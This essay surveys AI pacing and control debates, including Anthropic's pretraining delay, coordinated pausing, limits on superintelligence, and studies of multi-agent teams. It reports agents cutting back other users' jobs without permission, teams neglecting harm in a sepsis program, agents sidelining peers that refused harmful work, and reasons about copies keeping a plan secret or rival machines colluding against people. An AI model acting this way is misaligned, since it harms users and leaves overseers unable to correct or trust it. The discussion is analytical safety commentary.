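In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural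 break between training runs. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasters expected more from another measure, a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The median estimates are:

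| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and the forecasters think the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The forecasters also assume that developers keep to the delay throughout and, for the longer delay, that it applies to every small improvement.

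Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

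One of StanislavKrym's readers defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose that the company gives AI an 80% chance of turning out well if it leads, and a 60% chance if less careful rivals do. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. But suppose that a pause by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, and let *q* be the probability that the rivals would follow its example. The company should stop if

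0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) > 0.80

which means that *q* must be above about 57%. The difficulty is that each company can regard itself as the careful one. If all of them do, and none expects the others to follow, all of them will carry on.

Agreed limits could help with this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They argue that people might be unable to control a machine vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

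Such an agreement needs a measure that companies can't easily evade, and perplexity, which OpenAI suggested, has the weaknesses that Kaplan pointed out. The agreement also needs a way to catch and punish cheating. An older scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, would use safety tests instead. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who also pause related work until they meet agreed safety thresholds. In its simplest version, only public pressure makes developers comply. Anthropic's delay is even weaker in one respect, because it doesn't oblige any rival to pause.

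An agreed limit would last only if it covered Chinese developers as well as American ones. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries could use a hotline to warn each other of accidents, but it wouldn't limit what either builds. Even a promise by both governments to keep people involved in military decisions wouldn't guarantee human control, because an officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's choice of target is involved in the decision but can't correct it.

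### Should people ever hand over decisions?

A few days before these proposals, the heads of AI companies had argued in public over whether people should give up control willingly. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. Supporters compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

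Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He has also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine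 human oversight.

The three men therefore agree that people should keep authority over society. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether people could surrender that authority or become unable to exercise it. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but delegating many tasks can add up to handing over government. A city council might hand over its traffic lights, then its police rosters and finally its budget. If the councillors could no longer understand the budget or change it without causing chaos, they would have only formal authority.

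*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* more openly defends handing control to AI. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI with the right goals might make better decisions and even increase people's effective control of events. Refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake. This is a strong argument if people know that the machine has the right goals. Since they may be wrong about that, they have good reason to prefer arrangements they can reverse, even if the decisions are somewhat worse.

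### Do copies work as one?

Copies of a machine seem more able to act together than rival companies. They start with the same trained network, so they have the same abilities and tendencies, and they can exchange pages of text in seconds. Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies is alarming mainly because he assumes they would cooperate.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, shows that very large teams of agents can do useful work. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), the group that found the proof had about ten thousand agents running at once and able to message each other. But OpenAI's researchers decided which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and carried ideas from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the teamwork added.

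Agents with the same network don't necessarily have the same aims, because their instructions differ. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, had between 4 and 16 users share a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In some runs one agent acted for everyone, and in others each user had a separate agent. These are the average values of the completed work, as a share of the best possible result:

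| Model | One agent for all users | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams were more passive. Among Sonnet 5's agents that could exchange messages, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on some other companies' models often stopped or cut back each other's jobs without permission, while Opus 5's never did. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent.

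Agents can also fail together when they share a task. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and sending the other 73 patients home at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

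A single agent usually gave more weight to catching cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points below the single agent's. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five tested, at 3 points. A model's general ability therefore poorly predicted how safely a team of its copies would behave.

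Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm and try to repair it. Across the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team, but adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. This explanation fit the news task less well. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help on either task. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what the finished system had to achieve.

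An earlier study, Shen, Zhu and colleagues' *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), found that similar teams achieved more of their business goals than individual agents did, but followed their developer's ethical guidelines less closely. When some agents in a simulated consultancy refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A few well-behaved copies may therefore be unable to stop a group unless they also tell people what it is doing.

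A group whose members think alike can find it harder to divide up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave nine agents a choice between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The agents complete six of the eight possible jobs if they all choose the larger service, but 7.4 on average if each independently chooses it about 74% of the time. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss in several models, because identical agents then had a reason to choose differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning kept crowding onto the slower road. In one comparison they averaged 80.2 minutes, while human participants averaged 43.5.

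More agents also mean more communication. If every member of a team can message every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and ten thousand form about 50 million. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance first rose and then fell as teams grew. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with equal computing budgets. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

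Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how many agents in a team really contribute independent evidence. A simple case shows why this matters. If the errors of 100 agents have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9.2

independent ones. With that correlation, no number of agents is worth more than ten independent ones.

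These results are evidence against the idea that a million copies of a machine would automatically act as a single mind. They are less reassuring about the future, because a leader or a few clear instructions removed many of the failures. Developers have strong commercial reasons to make such improvements, and a machine planning against its makers could use them too.

### General superiority from narrow parts

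If teams of models work well enough, developers might assemble a generally superior system without building any single model that is generally superior. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that parallel teams of ten agents based on a small model overtook the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. The comparison probably favours the small model, because the study counted only its computer time but used the price per word for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the result suggests that a limit on the ability of individual models, such as the one OpenAI proposes, could fail to restrict what many weaker models can do together.

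Covering every field with specialists is harder than adding more copies. Suppose an organisation has twenty programs, each better than any person in its own field. Many problems involve several fields, and there are 1,140 ways to choose three of the twenty programs. Something must choose which programs to use and notice when their answers conflict, as with Yampolskiy's combination of all existing programs. Kim and colleagues found that agents working separately amplified errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a central agent checked their work.

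So the assembled system would be generally superior only if the coordinator were good enough. If people coordinated the work, as OpenAI's researchers did with their ten thousand agents, the makers and their machines together would be generally superior, but the machines alone might not be. People would also keep some ability to direct and correct the work. But a slow coordinator delays the rest of the system, so a company with rivals would be tempted to give that job to a machine too.

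### Would rival machines check one another?

People might still be safe if machines from different developers watched each other. An AI working for one company has a reason to expose a rival's AI that steals or lies, and it may understand the other machine's methods better than any person could.

This protection depends on the machines being different enough. Suppose that ten machines must all keep a plan secret, and that each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is

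0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 80%. Being alike made it harder for the nine agents to divide up their jobs, but it could make a conspiracy easier to keep secret. Mutual review also failed in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, which is another reason not to rely on copies to check one another. But each team used only one model, so the experiments don't show how well rival models would do.

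Rival machines could also make a deal with each other if both would gain more from it than from serving people. Limiting contact between the machines and rewarding reports that prove true can make this less likely, but people would have to be able to check the reports.

Even machines that never cooperated could leave people with less control. Their rivalry might prevent any one of them from dominating the world while still pushing every company and government to delegate more to machines. Such competition is one possible cause of gradual disempowerment.
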